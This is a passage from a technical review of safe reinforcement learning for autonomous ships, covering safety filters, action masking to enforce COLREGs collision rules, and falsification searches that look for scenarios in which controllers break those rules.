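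They then continued training the unsafe policies with the new filter active and a penalty for each correction. No collisions occurred during this training, and when they removed the filter afterward, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometer instead of 0.89. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) similarly included a stopping maneuver in the filter used to train a four-legged robot. In unfamiliar simulated environments, the robot's success rate was up to 42.4 percentage points higher than with Yang and colleagues' method.

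Xu and colleagues replaced all 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings from the roundabout with filtered policies. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions. Much of this gain came from entering gaps that human drivers leave to traffic with the right of way. The policies were likely to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle if it was more than 1.4 seconds away, while the threshold for human drivers was 3.9 seconds. The filter contains no right-of-way rule, so it accepts any entry that avoids a collision. A ship controlled this way could therefore break the COLREGs even if it never collided with anything.

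Braking is also a weaker fallback at sea, because a ship takes much longer to stop than a car and can still lie in another ship's path once it has stopped.

### A filter on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a barrier-based filter on VISTA, a modified full-size F-16. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. Instead of switching to it abruptly, the filter blended the pilot's command with the backup command as (1 − w) × pilot + w × backup, where w rose smoothly from almost 0 far from a limit to 1 at the limit.

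In September 2024, the aircraft completed 14 tests in five flights. The limits included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, the edge of a permitted airspace, and a load between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot tried to exceed them. The filter kept the aircraft within the altitude and airspace limits, but the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter had restricted the load command assuming that the aircraft would follow it with a simple delay, but the real response was more complicated. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

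These flights show that a filter built on a simplified model can work on a real, fast vehicle, and that small violations can occur where the model is wrong. A human pilot gave the commands, so the flights don't show how well the filter would work with a learned policy.

### Does a filter cost performance?

A common objection to filters is that they block useful actions and so limit what a policy can achieve. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen with a *perfect filter*. They start from the largest set of states in which an agent can remain safe forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if it could take the agent out of this set, and always substitutes one that cannot. Their theorem has three parts:

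1. The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever its policy proposes.
2. Any RL algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges when the filter is part of the environment.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the same policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

The third part holds because the filter turns every policy into a safe one and leaves every safe policy unchanged. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result among safe policies.

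The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that the environment's behavior and the reward function do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. It answers the objection in principle, because any lasting loss compared with the best safe policy must come from an imperfect filter or incomplete learning. It does not cover how long learning takes.

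A perfect filter is rarely available. Oh and colleagues note that the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond six continuous state variables. An encounter between two ships has seven (two for relative position, one for relative heading, two speeds and two turning rates), and the filter must also keep track of time. The safe set must allow for everything the other ship might do, so it may be very small if that ship can steer freely.

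The researchers therefore tested approximate filters on a simulated car that either drove to a goal or followed a circle. They trained each method five times per task. A filter that simulated a stopping maneuver before each action prevented all violations, and its policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. A standard algorithm that limits expected cost had the most violations on the goal task and the second most on the circle task. These results support the theorem, but they come from a setting where stopping is always safe.

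### Why deadlines are harder than forbidden regions

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), illustrates a standard distinction with a robot in an office building. "Never enter the conference room while it is occupied" is a *safety* formula, and "eventually visit the break room" is a *guarantee* formula. Barrier functions suit safety formulas because the robot's current state determines how close it is to the forbidden room. But no single action violates the guarantee formula, because the robot can always visit the break room later.

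The duty to turn within 75 seconds once an encounter has lasted a minute lies between the two. It requires an action, but because it has a time limit, it can be restated as a forbidden region. The filter needs a clock that starts with the encounter and a record of the ship's heading at that moment. The forbidden region consists of the states in which the clock has reached 135 seconds and the ship has never been 20 degrees to starboard of the recorded heading during the permitted period.

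A filter that acts only at the edge of this region would be too late. Müller and colleagues' simulated ship needs about 53 seconds to turn 20 degrees from a steady course, so it has to start turning no later than 82 seconds after the encounter begins. A ship still on its old course at 90 seconds has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer comply. The filter therefore has to predict whole maneuvers, as Xu and colleagues do with braking.

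The same maneuver must also end the collision risk within 210 seconds, which usually takes a larger turn. The duty begins abruptly, when the other ship's movements complete the conditions for an encounter, so the filter must ensure beforehand that a compliant maneuver will be available. Krasowski and Althoff use action masking for this problem, which restricts the policy to maneuvers that a program has already checked against the collision rules.

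## Allowing only verified maneuvers

At every time step, the program that supervises Krasowski and Althoff's 2024 agent identifies which collision rule applies and searches for maneuvers that satisfy it. The agent can choose only from these maneuvers, both during and after training, so it never practices breaking the rule.

### A ranked list of rules

The program follows a *rulebook*, a set of formulas ranked by priority. The emergency rule ranks highest, the three give-way rules share the middle rank, and the stand-on rule ranks lowest. The formulas for the give-way rules are much like those already described. Once one give-way rule applies, the other two are suspended until the collision risk is over.

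The emergency rule covers a ship that fails to act as it should. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) traces its priority to Rule 2(b), which puts avoiding a collision above strict compliance, and Rule 17(b), which requires the stand-on vessel to maneuver if the give-way vessel does too little. As a formula, the rule is:

```
G( emergency  ⇒  ( emergency_maneuver  U  emergency_resolved ) )
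```

### Tracking which rule applies

A *statechart* is a diagram of states with conditions for moving between them. This one has six states, and each determines what the policy may do:

| State | When it applies | What the policy may choose |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | At the start, and whenever no collision rule applies | Any of 49 combinations of acceleration and turning rate |
| Stand-on | The other ship has to give way | Hold course and speed |
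| Head-on | The ships meet head-on | Verified turns to starboard |
| Crossing | The ego vessel has to give way in a crossing | Verified turns to starboard |
| Overtaking | The ego vessel is overtaking | Verified turns to one side, which the program selects |
| Emergency | The other ship could reach the ego vessel's path within three minutes | The emergency maneuver |

Krasowski and Althoff prove that two ships can never satisfy the conditions for more than one of the four encounter states at once. The statechart also supplies the memory that time-dependent rules require, since the policy is a small network that receives only 27 numbers about the present moment.

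Suppose the northbound ship in the earlier crossing example is the ego vessel, a 175-meter container ship, and both ships travel at 7.5 meters per second. The collision risk arises when they are about 4.5 km apart, seven minutes before they would collide. The program predicts both ships' positions, assuming they hold course and speed. Because the predicted crossing persists, the program moves to the crossing state at once, without waiting 60 seconds to see whether the crossing lasts.

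### Searching for a turn that works

The program then looks for maneuvers made of 40-second segments:

1. It takes each turning rate that changes the heading by at least 20 degrees in one segment. Two of the available rates do so. The gentler one turns the ship 28 degrees and the sharper one 41 degrees.
2. It simulates the turn while the other ship holds course and speed. The maneuver passes if the ships' outlines never overlap on the way and no collision risk remains at the end. For the first test, the program enlarges the other ship's outline as a safety margin.
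3. If the turn fails, the program adds a segment, in which the ship either keeps turning or straightens out and holds its speed or accelerates. Once the ship has straightened out, it must keep the same acceleration.
4. The search stops as soon as a maneuver passes, or fails when the maneuver would exceed 200 seconds.

The restriction in step 3 keeps the search small. With four choices of acceleration, each turning rate gives only 17 different five-segment maneuvers. If the ship could choose freely among turning and the four accelerations in every segment after the first, there would be 625.

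The collision-risk test in this version requires a wider berth than the 2021 formula. It uses a circle with a radius of three ship lengths around the other ship and covers speeds up to 1 meter per second above or below the ego vessel's. Adding one ship length for the ego vessel gives a required passing distance of about 700 meters. The northbound ship would pass the other at about 1 km after the gentler turn and 1.5 km after the sharper one, so both turns meet the requirement after a single segment.

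If the risk arose only five minutes before the collision, perhaps because the westbound ship had just changed course, the gentler turn would no longer be enough. The ships would pass about 700 meters apart, or 600 if the westbound ship were 1 meter per second faster. The program would have to extend the gentler turn to 55 degrees, while the sharper turn would still be verified immediately.

The program passes the verified turns to the policy as a *mask*. The policy assigns a probability to every action, and the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest. If the policy gave the gentler turn 2 percent and the sharper one 6 percent, it now chooses them with 25 and 75 percent probability. The ship carries out the chosen turn for at least 40 seconds. If the risk remains, the policy can choose only among verified continuations.

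Learning therefore has a limited role during an encounter. The policy can decide how sharply to give way, but it has no choice of maneuver when the ship is the stand-on vessel or in an emergency. Its main task is to steer toward the destination when these restrictions do not apply.

### Predicting everywhere the other ship could be

The search for a give-way maneuver assumes that the other ship holds its course, as the COLREGs require in a crossing. Allowing for every possible movement of the other ship could leave the ego vessel with very few options. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes this problem with cars at urban intersections. The safety check ignored right-of-way rules, so the cars waited until an intersection was certain to be free and reached their destinations much less often.

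However, a ship that relied entirely on others' compliance would be unprepared for a violation, so the emergency check uses *set-based prediction*, which calculates a region containing every position the other ship could reach. The program models that ship as a point that can accelerate in any direction by up to 0.045 meters per second squared and travel at up to 10 meters per second. It then enlarges the region to allow for the hull in every possible orientation. The emergency rule applies if the region overlaps the ego vessel's predicted path at any time in the next 180 seconds, assuming the ego vessel holds course and speed.

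Now suppose the westbound ship is the ego vessel and the northbound ship fails to give way. The westbound ship must hold its course until the emergency check triggers, roughly four minutes before the collision, at a distance of about 2.5 km.

The check can also interrupt a correct maneuver. In 180 seconds, the other ship can be up to 729 meters (½ × 0.045 × 180²) from where it would be if it held its course, so a pass at 700 meters satisfies the give-way search but can still trigger the emergency rule. In the five-minute example, the gentler turn would probably trigger it after the first segment. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that the program must detect encounters early enough to prevent these interruptions.

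The prediction covers everything the other ship could do only if the assumed limits are high enough. At 7.5 meters per second, the ego vessel's top turning rate produces a sideways acceleration of 0.225 meters per second squared, five times the limit assumed for the other ship. If the other ship were equally agile and turned 90 degrees, after three minutes it would be about 1.6 km from its position on the old course, far outside the predicted region. Krasowski and Althoff state that the limits must cover the behavior of real vessels, but their constructed scenarios don't test this because the ships in them sail almost straight. *Staying on Spec* derives such regions from data, which could provide better-supported limits.

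### Three emergency maneuvers

In an emergency, a separate controller steers the ship and can use its full turning rate and acceleration. It has three modes:

- In *ahead* mode, the other ship is within 45 degrees of the bow and coming roughly toward the ego vessel. Steering for its stern would bring the ships closer to a head-on meeting, so the ego vessel turns 90 degrees instead. If the emergency continues after the ego vessel has moved 525 meters, the controller switches to base mode.
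- In *stern* mode, the other ship is almost directly behind and still fairly far away. The ego vessel accelerates straight ahead for a minute. The controller uses this mode only if accelerating would take the ship clear of the entire predicted region.
- In *base* mode, which covers all other cases, the ego vessel steers for a point behind the other ship's stern.

The emergency ends when the other ship is behind the ego vessel, moving away and more than two ship lengths distant. (The published formula has the last inequality the wrong way round, but the text gives the intended meaning.)

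For the westbound ship in the example, the controller selects base mode. The northbound ship is ahead and to port, and its stern lies farther to port, so the westbound ship turns to port. This conflicts with Rule 17(c), under which a stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side, if circumstances allow. The northbound ship might still give way by turning to starboard, which would bring the two ships toward each other. The rulebook has no formula for Rule 17(c), so the agent can make this turn without violating the rulebook.

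### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that the statechart, starting from "no conflict", satisfies the ranked rulebook. The second is that the ship complies with the rulebook if its policy is limited to the permitted actions in each state. Together they guarantee that no policy restricted in this way, however badly trained, can break the formalized rules, provided the assumptions introduced earlier hold. These include exact observation of a single other ship, known ship dynamics and a starting situation in which no collision rule applies.

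The ship did not collide in tests, but the theorems do not guarantee that it never will. The law requires a ship in an emergency to minimize the risk of collision but does not define how, so Krasowski and Althoff state that they cannot verify that their maneuvers do so. In the proof, the ship obeys the emergency rule because it carries out the maneuver that the controller prescribes, but the proof does not show that this maneuver will end the emergency.

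### When no maneuver passes the check

The second theorem also depends on the search finding a compliant maneuver whenever the ship must give way. If every candidate fails, the search returns an empty result, which, according to the paper, means that the ego vessel is the stand-on vessel and can only hold its course. Taken literally, this rule would make a give-way vessel without a verified maneuver continue toward the collision. In the crossing example, the vessel would miss the 130-second deadline for its turn before the emergency rule took over.

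Krasowski and Althoff recognize part of this problem. They tune the time limits by hand so that a ship can satisfy the rules, and suggest that theorem-proving software might eventually verify the choice. A proof would be difficult because positions and speeds vary continuously. Until there is one, the guarantee also depends on the assumption that the search always succeeds. The tests recorded no violations, but the ships in them sailed almost straight, which rarely creates an encounter at short notice.

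If no choice passed the check, Krasowski's earlier car agents fell back on a separate planner that braked or kept a safe distance from the car ahead. A more general solution uses a *control invariant set*, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system within that set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes this as one way to define safe actions. For a ship, the set would also have to account for the time left to complete a turn. The emergency controller could serve as the fallback if the program switched to it as soon as the search failed.

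### Testing the agent

Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 encounters and used 70 percent for training and the rest for testing. Each ship started 2 to 3.5 km from the point of closest approach, moving at 3 to 7 meters per second. The other ship kept an almost constant course and speed and never reacted to the ego vessel. Some encounters may fall outside the theorems' assumptions because a ship moving at 7 meters per second covers 2 km in 286 seconds, so a collision risk within the 420-second look-ahead could already exist at the start.

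They compared three types of agent:

- The *baseline* agent received a penalty for collisions but no information about the traffic rules.
- The *rule-reward* agent also received a hand-designed reward for complying with the COLREGs.
- The *verified* agent had the same reward as the rule-reward agent and could choose only verified actions.

They trained ten agents of each type from different random seeds, for three million steps each. They also tested the first two types with verification added after training. The averages for the 600 test encounters were:

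| Agent | Reached destination | Collisions | Violations per episode | Average duration | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 566 s | – |
| Rule-reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 544 s | – |
| Baseline, verification added later | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 678 s | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward, verification added later | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 702 s | 9.96% |
| Verified from the start | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 647 s | 6.18% |

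The verified agent reached its destination about as often as the baseline agent and 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agent, whose episodes were also shorter. This is a small drawback given that verification eliminated collisions, which otherwise occurred in about one of every 35 episodes. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that verification makes the task harder because the agent often has to complete an avoidance maneuver before it can steer freely again, which also limits what it can explore.

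The violation count rises by one per encounter when a give-way vessel fails to maneuver properly, but by one per time step when a stand-on vessel breaks its duty. An average of 2.24 violations per episode therefore does not mean that the agent mishandled more than two encounters. The reward for compliance reduced the count by only 15 percent compared with the baseline.

The test was also unusually demanding for stand-on vessels. The other ship never gave way, so a verified agent on a collision course had to wait for an emergency before taking evasive action. This probably explains much of the time the agent spent under emergency control, about four steps per episode. The test covered encounters with a ship that ignores the rules, but not with one that gives way late or turns unexpectedly.

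### Adding the safeguard after training

Verification prevented collisions and violations whether or not agents trained with it. But when it was added only after training, the rule-reward agent's success rate fell from 90.7 to 47.6 percent.

Krasowski and Althoff attribute this to *distribution shift*, meaning that the agent met situations that were rare or absent in its training. An agent trained without verification might learn to pass ahead of the other ship and head straight for its destination. Once verification is added, it has to turn away, perhaps by more than it ever did in training, and then find its way back from an unfamiliar position. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same mechanism in robots that learn from demonstrations. A safety filter changes the robot's actions and therefore the situations that follow, and the robot has to remain competent in them even though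 the demonstrations may not cover them.

The episode lengths support this explanation. The time limit was 1,700 seconds, but the rule-reward agent's episodes averaged 702 seconds with verification. Even if its successful voyages had taken the shortest possible time, its failed ones could have averaged at most about 930 seconds. Many of them must have ended because the ship stopped or left the permitted area, so running out of time on detours cannot explain all the failures.

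Training with the safeguard avoids this problem, but *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter, as Yang and colleagues' robot did. This dependence is acceptable if the filter always stays on. Cinun and Hu found that their agents still performed well with the filter off, which they attribute to training with a filter that always checks for a way to recover.

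Krasowski recommends keeping safety terms in the reward even when a program verifies every action, because the agent may then rely less on the verification. The verified ship agent follows this advice, with a reward for compliance and a small penalty for emergency control. It used emergency control less than the agents that received verification later, but the experiment does not show whether this was due to the reward or to training with the mask. Krasowski and Althoff report no test of the verified agent without its mask, so it is unclear how much of the rules the policy itself learned.

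### Why recorded traffic hid the difference

On the 49 encounters from AIS data, adding verification later did much less harm:

| Agent | Reached destination without verification | Reached destination with verification | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.1% | 78.3% | 2.35% |
| Rule-reward | 84.7% | 82.4% | 1.84% |
| Verified from the start | – | 78.2% | 2.98% |

These encounters were milder than the constructed ones, and the selection did not require the ships to be on a collision course. The safeguard was therefore needed less often, and the agents faced situations closer to those in training. For the rule-reward agent, the share of steps under emergency control was less than a fifth of that in the constructed encounters.

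The apparent disadvantage of the verified agent is not statistically significant. With 49 encounters, one encounter changes an agent's success rate by two percentage points. The collision rate of 0.41 percent for both agents without verification amounts to two collisions in 490 runs. These results suggest that the agents can handle some real traffic patterns, but provide little evidence about rare dangers. A developer who tested only on recorded traffic might conclude that a safeguard can be added at any time, and discover the loss of performance only in a difficult encounter.

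### Extending the method to continuous actions

The agent can choose from only 49 ordinary actions, so a program can check candidate turns one at a time. It could not check every option this way under continuous control, which would allow any turning rate within the ship's limits.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends action masking to continuous actions. Its methods map the policy's choices into a permitted set and work with PPO. In its experiments, masking improved the final policy and reduced the experience needed to learn it. However, someone must supply the permitted set, and it must be convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. According to the paper, finding this set can be a major challenge, especially if it changes from one state to the next, as it would for a ship in an encounter. In overtaking, the permitted set may not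 be convex, because a sufficient turn to either side may be allowed while the smaller turns between them are not. A program could avoid this problem by choosing a side first, as the 2024 agent does.

Safety filters offer another approach. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023) combines RL with a predictive safety filter for ships. To guarantee compliance with the COLREGs, such a filter would also need the temporal rules and their deadlines. Krasowski suggests calculating the regions in which a vehicle complies with its rules over time, then correcting each action so that the vehicle stays inside them. She describes an open problem: finding an efficient, general method that handles continuous actions, complex traffic rules and other traffic that the agent cannot control. Müller and colleagues use continuous actions without a mask, so their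 agent can break the rules. They try to make violations rarer by training it on the encounters in which it fails.

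## Searching for scenarios that break a rule

*Falsification* is a search for a *counterexample*, a scenario in which a system breaks its specification. For a ship, a program simulates an encounter, calculates the robustness of the resulting voyage and uses that number to choose the next encounter. The program treats the controller as a black box, so the same search can test a neural network or a conventional planner.

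### The search problem

Let x₀ be the starting positions, headings and speeds of both ships, and let u be the sequence of accelerations and turning commands for the other ship, the *adversary vessel*. If the simulation has no random element, x₀ and u determine the whole voyage. Falsification of a rule φ is then an optimization problem:

```
minimize  ρ(φ, voyage(x₀, u))   over all permitted x₀ and u
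```

Here ρ is the robustness, and the search can stop as soon as it finds a negative value. Müller and colleagues pick x₀ at random and search only over u. An episode has 80 steps with two inputs each, so u can contain up to 160 numbers. They stop each search after 320 simulations if it has found no violation.

Ordinary robustness would guide this search badly because a ship can satisfy a give-way rule simply by never triggering it. Müller and colleagues therefore score the "if" and "then" parts of the rule separately. If no rule applied in a scenario, its score is a large constant plus the margin by which the scenario failed to trigger one. If a rule did apply, the score is the margin by which the ego vessel fulfilled its duty. The search minimizes this score, so it first moves the adversary vessel into an encounter, then looks for an encounter that the ego vessel handles badly.

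Consider a search over a single number. Suppose the northbound ship's controller waits 60 seconds after the collision risk arises and then turns 60 degrees to starboard. The westbound ship is on a collision course, and the search can choose its speed between 2.5 and 12.5 meters per second, the range of starting speeds in Müller and colleagues' crossings. As a simple score, take the passing distance minus the required 1.8 km (ignoring the time the turn takes):

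| Speed of the westbound ship | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | +346 m |
| 5 m/s | +209 m |
| 7.5 m/s | +109 m |
| 10 m/s | +35 m |
| 12.5 m/s | −23 m |

The controller fails if the westbound ship travels faster than about 11.4 meters per second. A tester who tried only the first four speeds would miss this failure, although the falling scores suggest it.

### What a search can prove

A negative robustness value means that the controller broke the formula in the simulator, and anyone can confirm this by running the scenario again. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for falsification tools in which an independent program checks the reported violations. The program could not confirm some results from one tool, which ignores how a signal behaves between samples. Whether a confirmed violation would also occur at sea depends on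 how accurately the simulator represents the ships.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. It may have run out of simulations or settled in a *local minimum*, where every small change raises the score although a violation exists elsewhere. Manganaris and colleagues therefore describe falsification as effective for finding bugs but weaker than verification. A tester also cannot apply the usual statistical bound for tests with no failures, because it assumes independently drawn scenarios, and a guided search chooses each scenario based on earlier results.

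Some tools try to estimate what a search has missed. Part-X, one of the methods in the competition, divides the space of inputs into regions and estimates what share of the inputs would cause a violation. For a requirement on the gap between the last two cars in a line of five, Part-X found no violation in ten attempts, and its upper limit for the violating share was zero at 95 percent confidence. But two other tools each found a violation of the same requirement in eight of ten attempts. The zero estimate did not rule out violations, though the violating inputs may occupy only a tiny part of the space.

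### How the algorithms search

*Simulated annealing* works with one scenario at a time. The program makes a random change and keeps it if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T decreases during the search. In the example, a change from 10 to 7.5 meters per second raises the score by 74 meters. The program would accept this change 48 percent of the time at T = 100, but only about 2 percent of the time at T = 20. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave a local minimum. The method is simple, but it can waste many simulations when a scenario contains many numbers.

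In *particle swarm optimization* (PSO), a group of candidate scenarios moves through the search space. At each step, a candidate keeps some of its previous motion and also moves toward the best scenario it has visited and the best that any candidate has visited. If the best scenario so far has a westbound ship at 10 meters per second and the other candidates have slower ships, this pulls them toward higher speeds. A good scenario quickly influences the whole group, but the group can also gather around a local minimum before any candidate has explored the region with the violation.

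*CMA-ES*, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, describes promising scenarios with a Gaussian distribution, which can be pictured as a cloud of candidates. It repeats three steps:

1. **Sample.** The program draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m, overall spread σ and covariance matrix C. The matrix determines the shape of the cloud, including which numbers tend to vary together.
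2. **Rank.** It simulates each candidate and orders them by score.
3. **Update.** It moves m to a weighted average of the best candidates. It then stretches C in the directions that led to better scores. If successive moves of m point the same way, σ grows; if they tend to cancel out, σ shrinks.

Suppose the first sample contains speeds of 5, 6, 7.5 and 10 meters per second. The two fastest have the lowest scores. With weights of two-thirds for the best and one-third for the second best, the new mean is 9.2, so the next sample is more likely to include a speed above 11.4. When the search also covers the westbound ship's heading, C can capture that certain combinations of speed and heading are dangerous.

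CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so the large constant that Müller and colleagues add when no rule applies does not distort its updates. The method still needs enough rounds to adapt the shape of its sampling distribution. With 20 candidates per round, 320 simulations would allow only 16 updates for up to 160 numbers. Müller and colleagues tried CMA-ES, PSO and simulated annealing because these methods suit nonlinear systems with many variables.

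The *cross-entropy method* also samples from a probability distribution. The program might simulate 100 scenarios, keep the ten with the lowest scores, fit a new distribution to those ten and sample again. A single Gaussian fits poorly if failures occur in two separate regions, such as crossings with very fast ships and head-on encounters at an unusual angle. A mixture of several Gaussians can fit both regions, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same few scenarios.

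*Bayesian optimization* suits slow simulators because it puts more computation into choosing each test. It usually fits a *Gaussian process* to the scores so far, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested scenario. The next test is often the scenario where the prediction minus twice the uncertainty is lowest. After tests at 5 and 7.5 meters per second, the model might predict +60 ± 10 meters at 9 meters per second and +10 ± 40 at 12.5. The values are then 40 and −70, so the program tests the faster ship. The predictions become less useful as the number of variables grows, because the tested scenarios cover less of the space.

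Path-planning methods build a scenario piece by piece. A *rapidly exploring random tree* starts from the initial positions of the ships. The program repeatedly chooses a random target state, finds the closest state already in the tree and simulates a short continuation from there toward the target. Some branches may reach a violation. Müller and colleagues explain that such methods work well with many state variables but do worse when failures occupy only a small part of the search space. They also require access to the system's current state, which a strict black-box test does not provide.

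A *learned adversary* is an RL policy that steers the other ship and earns a reward for provoking violations. It can react to the ego vessel at each step, which helps in long encounters. Müller and colleagues call the training tedious and note that it must be repeated for each system under test.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP 2026. They tried to break requirements for simulated systems that included an automatic transmission, a line of cars, a pacemaker and an aircraft. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The results below are for the automatic transmission with restricted throttle and brake inputs. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations they took:

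| Method | Car stays below 120 for 20 s | Car stays in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | Same for fourth gear | If engine speed stays below 3,000, car stays below 50 for 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 10 (1.5) | 10 (48) | 10 (472) |
| ATheNA (simulated annealing) | 0 | 10 (13) | 10 (119) | 9 (294) |
| ForeSee (CMA-ES on parts of the formula) | 8 (473) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (40) | 10 (252) |
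| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimization) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (37) | 6 (782) |
| CRLFal (learned adversary) | 10 (31) | 10 (13) | 10 (23) | 10 (53) |
| GLLMPro (large language model) | 10 (1) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (161) | 9 (317) |

Random search violated the third-gear requirement almost immediately, so a guided search could hardly do better. It never violated the first speed limit, where failures are rarer. On the last requirement, it succeeded more often than Bayesian optimization. A study that reports many counterexamples without a random baseline therefore gives little evidence that its search algorithm was useful.

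GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, based on the requirement and the scores so far. It broke the first speed limit on its first simulation in every attempt, probably because the inputs have names like "throttle" and "brake", which make full throttle an obvious guess. On the fourth-gear requirement, where the answer is less obvious, it needed more than three times as many simulations as random search.

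CRLFal succeeded in 158 of 160 attempts on the transmission and the line of cars, with a limit of 100 simulations per attempt. This suggests that training an adversary need not take many simulations. Its reward reflects how much the behavior at each step contributed to a violation, so it doesn't have to wait for a single score at the end.

The comparison is not entirely even, because ConBO-LS had to split its 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements, and ATheNA combined robustness with a score that its developers wrote by hand for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. The results also apply only loosely to ships. The throttle and brake could change only every five seconds in a short drive, so there were far fewer numbers to search than the 160 in a ship scenario.

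### Testing finished ship controllers

In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues used a Bayesian method to test the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. A Gaussian process predicts the robustness of untested encounters, and the program next simulates one with a low predicted score or high uncertainty. It stops when it finds a violation or when the model predicts with enough confidence that the system complies throughout the chosen range of encounters. Such a prediction is more informative than a search that simply finds no violation, but it depends on an assumption about how smoothly robustness changes between tests. That assumption is questionable near the boundary of an encounter type, where a small change in geometry can reverse the ships' roles.

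Pedersen and colleagues also recommend using robustness to choose new tests. They limit each score to between −1 and 1, which makes results easier to compare. Like tanh scaling, however, the limit gives less guidance to a search that starts far from a violation.

*Use of Falsification to Find Rare Failure Modes* (He, Stilwell and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that there are too many possible ship trajectories to explore completely. According to Müller and colleagues, its search uses the cross-entropy method with a mixture of Gaussians, and its score adds up distances from a collision over time. This score leads the search toward close encounters but, like a purely geometric reward, misses an unlawful port turn that keeps a safe distance.

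*Adaptive stress testing* treats the search as a series of decisions. At each step, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the other vessel's motion or an error in a sensor reading. It earns a reward for causing a failure, and the total is larger if the disturbances were likely. Engineers had used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system before *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied it to a small passenger ferry.

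Other studies focus on choosing the starting scene. *Scenario-based Testing of a Ship Collision Avoidance System* (Porres, Azimi and Lilius, 2020) trains a neural network during testing to recognize scenarios likely to be challenging, and the resulting test sets consisted mostly of challenging scenarios. In 2025, Frey, Kargén and Varró assessed several techniques for generating scenes for COLREGs tests. Müller and colleagues describe their approach as constraint satisfaction, in which a tester states conditions, such as another ship lying to starboard and both ships being on a collision course, and a solver finds matching scenes. This produces relevant encounters without simulating the controller, but it does not by itself show which ones the controller will mishandle.

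A search can also reveal steering problems unrelated to other traffic. *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for small changes to a planned route's waypoints that make the vessel's path unstable. The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that optimizes several objectives at once, to minimize the change to the route and maximize the instability. The experiments covered a simulated tanker and two underwater vehicles, with 30 runs per method and 10,000 simulations per run.

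The benefit over random search depended on the vessel. All three versions of the algorithm did clearly better than random search on the tanker, but none did on one of the underwater vehicles. On the other underwater vehicle, two versions beat random search and the third did worse, because it started only from slight variations of the original route and so didn't explore more distant ones. Starting near a familiar scenario can make the results more realistic, but the search may also miss other kinds of failure.

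### Absurd scenarios and unfair ones

A search may find a counterexample that would never occur at sea. The other ship might swerve at exactly the wrong moments, or steer straight at the ego vessel from so close that no controller could comply with the rule. Such a failure might reflect what the simulator lets the other ship do more than how good the controller is. Researchers have three main responses, each of which solves part of the problem.

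The simplest approach is to bound the adversary vessel's inputs. Müller and colleagues hold it to the same limits on acceleration and turning rate as the ego vessel. This excludes impossible movements but still permits odd ones, such as switching between acceleration and braking every 15 seconds, which no crew would do.

Likelihood terms penalize odd scenarios more directly. Suppose a tester models changes in the other ship's heading as independent Gaussian disturbances with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. In adaptive stress testing, a single 6-degree change reduces the log-likelihood by 4.5 relative to no change, while three 2-degree changes reduce it by only 1.5. If both cause a collision, the three small changes score higher. But the result is only as realistic as the probability model. A crew that misunderstands an encounter may hold the wrong course for several minutes, and a model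 of independent disturbances assigns that an extremely low probability. Nylænder and colleagues apply a related idea without probabilities by favoring small changes to the planned route.

Neither method determines who is at fault, so Müller and colleagues also require the adversary vessel to obey its own rules. Once it becomes the stand-on vessel in a crossing or overtaking encounter, the program sets its acceleration to zero and ends any turn. In a lasting head-on encounter, the adversary vessel also gives way by turning about 20 degrees to starboard, holding that course and later returning to its original one. The search can still vary how the ships approach each other, but it cannot make the adversary vessel swerve so that a correct maneuver fails.

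This makes a violation fairer evidence against the controller, but it also excludes dangers that a controller must handle. Real ships sometimes fail to give way or turn the wrong way, and a stand-on vessel must then eventually act. A thorough test program therefore needs a separate search with an adversary vessel that breaks the rules. The criterion in that search should be whether the ego vessel avoided a preventable collision, since the give-way formulas may no longer describe what a good seaman would do.

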